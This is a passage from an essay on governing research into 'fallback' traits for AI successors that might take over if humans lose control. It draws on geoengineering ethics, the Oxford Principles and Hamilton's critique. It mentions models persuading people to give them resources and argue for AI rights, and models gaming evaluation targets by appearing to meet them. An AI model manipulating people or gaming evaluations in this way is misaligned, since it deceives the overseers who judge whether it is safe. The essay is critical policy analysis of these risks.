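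It is safer to say that an AI's interests might count, but that this wouldn't entitle it to rule, than to reassure readers that no AI could ever matter morally. That claim would defeat the case for replacement if it were true, but nobody knows that it is, and even Kulveit rejects such denials. If people later found good evidence that some AI could suffer, they might conclude that the successionists had been right all along.

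### Keeping the results out of launch decisions

The careful abstract ends with a statement that the results are not evidence that a model is safe to release. Companies can ignore that statement, but researchers can follow a stricter rule in their own dealings with developers, under which results may count against releasing a model but never in favour of it. If a model hurts its opponents at a loss to itself in 60% of games, the company should know, since spite is dangerous even in an AI that people still control. A rate of 2% would not be a reason to release the model, because it might still escape.

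Researchers can make this rule easier to keep by publishing comparisons without a pass mark. A fallback plan needs to identify the worse of two AIs, which doesn't require declaring either good enough. The drawback is that companies tend to work harder towards a clear target, but such a target would also reward models for appearing to meet it. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit points out that some versions of ChatGPT 4o had already persuaded people to give them resources and argue for AI rights. He warns against mistaking better persuasion for progress in moral philosophy. An AI that was good at persuasion might do very well when judged against a list of a good successor's virtues.

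The same separation should apply to a company's safety case, its written argument that a model is safe enough to use. It should treat every loss of control as a complete failure, even if the company has used the best fallback methods available. Those methods should not count as a reason to use an unsafe model.

This rule deliberately ignores something that may be true, since a takeover by a less spiteful AI might be less bad. But moral hazard would cause harm in launch decisions, and leaving a small and doubtful benefit out of them loses very little. Completely separating the work from developers would go too far, because a training method achieves nothing unless somebody uses it on a real model. The staff who use it could have their own budget and no say over releases.

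Researchers can also pair their work with support for prevention. The geoengineering experiment by Antoan and colleagues gives some evidence that this helps. People who read about both geoengineering and cutting emissions became slightly more confident that cutting emissions would limit warming, while those who read only about geoengineering became, if anything, slightly less confident. But reading only about geoengineering also made people more worried about climate change, and adding the part about cutting emissions may have weakened that effect. A paper on AI successors that spends a page on promising alignment research might likewise make readers more hopeful about prevention but less alarmed.

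Making the fallback sound dreadful doesn't solve the problem either. In the 2019 experiment, an account that made geoengineering sound disastrous reduced support for cutting emissions, and so did a rosy account.

How a group spends its money is more convincing than any of this wording. A group that spends nine dollars on alignment for every dollar it spends on fallback plans can answer its critics better than one with a well-written disclaimer.

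### What geoengineering researchers tried

Geoengineering researchers have faced both charges for years. In 2009 a group of academics sent five rules to a British parliamentary committee, and the government later endorsed them. *The Oxford Principles* (Rayner, Heyward and colleagues, 2013) explains what each rule means. The table adapts the rules to successor research.

| Oxford principle | A version for successor research |
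|---|---|
| Regulate geoengineering as a public good | No company has exclusive control over methods for shaping a successor |
| Let the public take part in decisions | Researchers ask people outside the AI industry which outcomes they most want to avoid |
| Disclose plans and publish all results | Researchers also report failures, such as kindness that disappears after further training |
| Have independent bodies assess the effects | Outsiders check whether the work is making developers less careful |
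| Put governance in place before deployment | Regulators and companies agree on rules before anyone trains these traits into an advanced model |

Rayner and colleagues had to explain that the last principle "does not advocate eventual deployment", because a reader could easily take "before deployment" to mean that deployment was coming. A reader could likewise take "if humanity loses control" to mean that the loss of control was coming. AGU avoids this kind of misreading by saying that it takes no position on particular schemes and that none of them can replace deep cuts in emissions.

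A *Nature* editorial criticised the Oxford Principles for not telling researchers what to do. Rayner and colleagues replied that the methods differ too much for detailed rules, and that a principle against medical negligence is useful even though nobody can list every negligent act in advance. REF's *Guiding the Governance of Climate Geoengineering RD&D, Using the Oxford Principles* describes a way to make the principles more concrete. At each "stage gate", such as the move from a design to a prototype, researchers must show how they have met all five principles before going on. A philosopher writing about good successors might need to do little more than disclose her funding, while a company wanting to train a fallback trait into its best model would have to satisfy every rule.

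The comparison with geoengineering breaks down because the timing differs. Governments can research ways to cool the planet and leave them unused unless cutting emissions fails. But people have to make an AI less spiteful before alignment fails, while they still control its training, which means including the trait in a model they still hope to keep under control. So the rules for successor research have to apply before training, and researchers need to check that the fallback trait doesn't make a model harder to align.

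### Should the work stay private, or not happen at all?

In *Geoengineering*, the public ethicist Clive Hamilton argues against the idea that small experiments need no special oversight because they do no physical harm. He thinks the main dangers are political. Research can create a group with an interest in continuing it, and it can make a fallback seem normal, which gives politicians an excuse not to cut emissions. A handful of projects could together have this effect even if each was harmless.

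This is a serious objection to most of the advice about wording, since a hundred careful abstracts about AI takeovers could still make the subject feel ordinary. Only limits on the amount of research, or on who does it, would deal with that. Hamilton wants rules to come before research, though he doesn't call for a permanent ban, because he thinks scientists aren't entitled to develop something that nobody can yet control.

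Hamilton also writes that geoengineering research was under a near-unanimous taboo until 2006, because climate scientists feared how politicians might use it. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel-winning chemist, published an article proposing such research, and many others followed. Hamilton takes this history as evidence that the research was always political. It also suggests that a taboo may last only until one eminent person breaks it, and that people may then have no rules ready. The Oxford Principles came three years after Crutzen's article. Christiano broke the silence on AI successors in 2018.

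Keeping the work private would reduce moral cover but not moral hazard, if developers still saw the results. It would also stop outsiders from finding mistakes, and a leak could look far worse than a publication. Few people would have cared about Anthropic's "god in a box" slide if the company had published it years earlier with an explanation. Secrecy makes more sense for certain technical details. Someone who learns exactly how to make a model less spiteful may also learn how to make one more spiteful, so researchers could reasonably share the method only with people who need it.

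Some of the work probably shouldn't happen. A researcher who thinks an AI takeover is unlikely, and that her project would barely improve the outcome if one happened, would do better to work on alignment. The case is stronger for projects that would be useful even if people kept control, such as learning what makes models spiteful.

Researchers who publish should choose the place carefully, because readers judge a message partly by who delivers it. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment with 2,000 American voters. Support depended heavily on whether a message about geoengineering came from the voter's own party, and much less on whether it presented geoengineering as an addition to cutting emissions, a substitute for it or a moral hazard. Party loyalty is unusually strong, so the effect of the source may be smaller for AI. But the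 same paper would probably read differently on an AI company's blog, where it could look like an excuse, than at a conference on AI safety.

A technical conference or philosophy journal reaches fewer people, which is part of the reason to choose one, but it may miss the developers who could use the results. Newsletters and podcasts reach more people, but their editors and hosts often choose the headlines. A researcher invited to contribute to one can ask to approve the title, and decline if the host won't include the word "if" in it.
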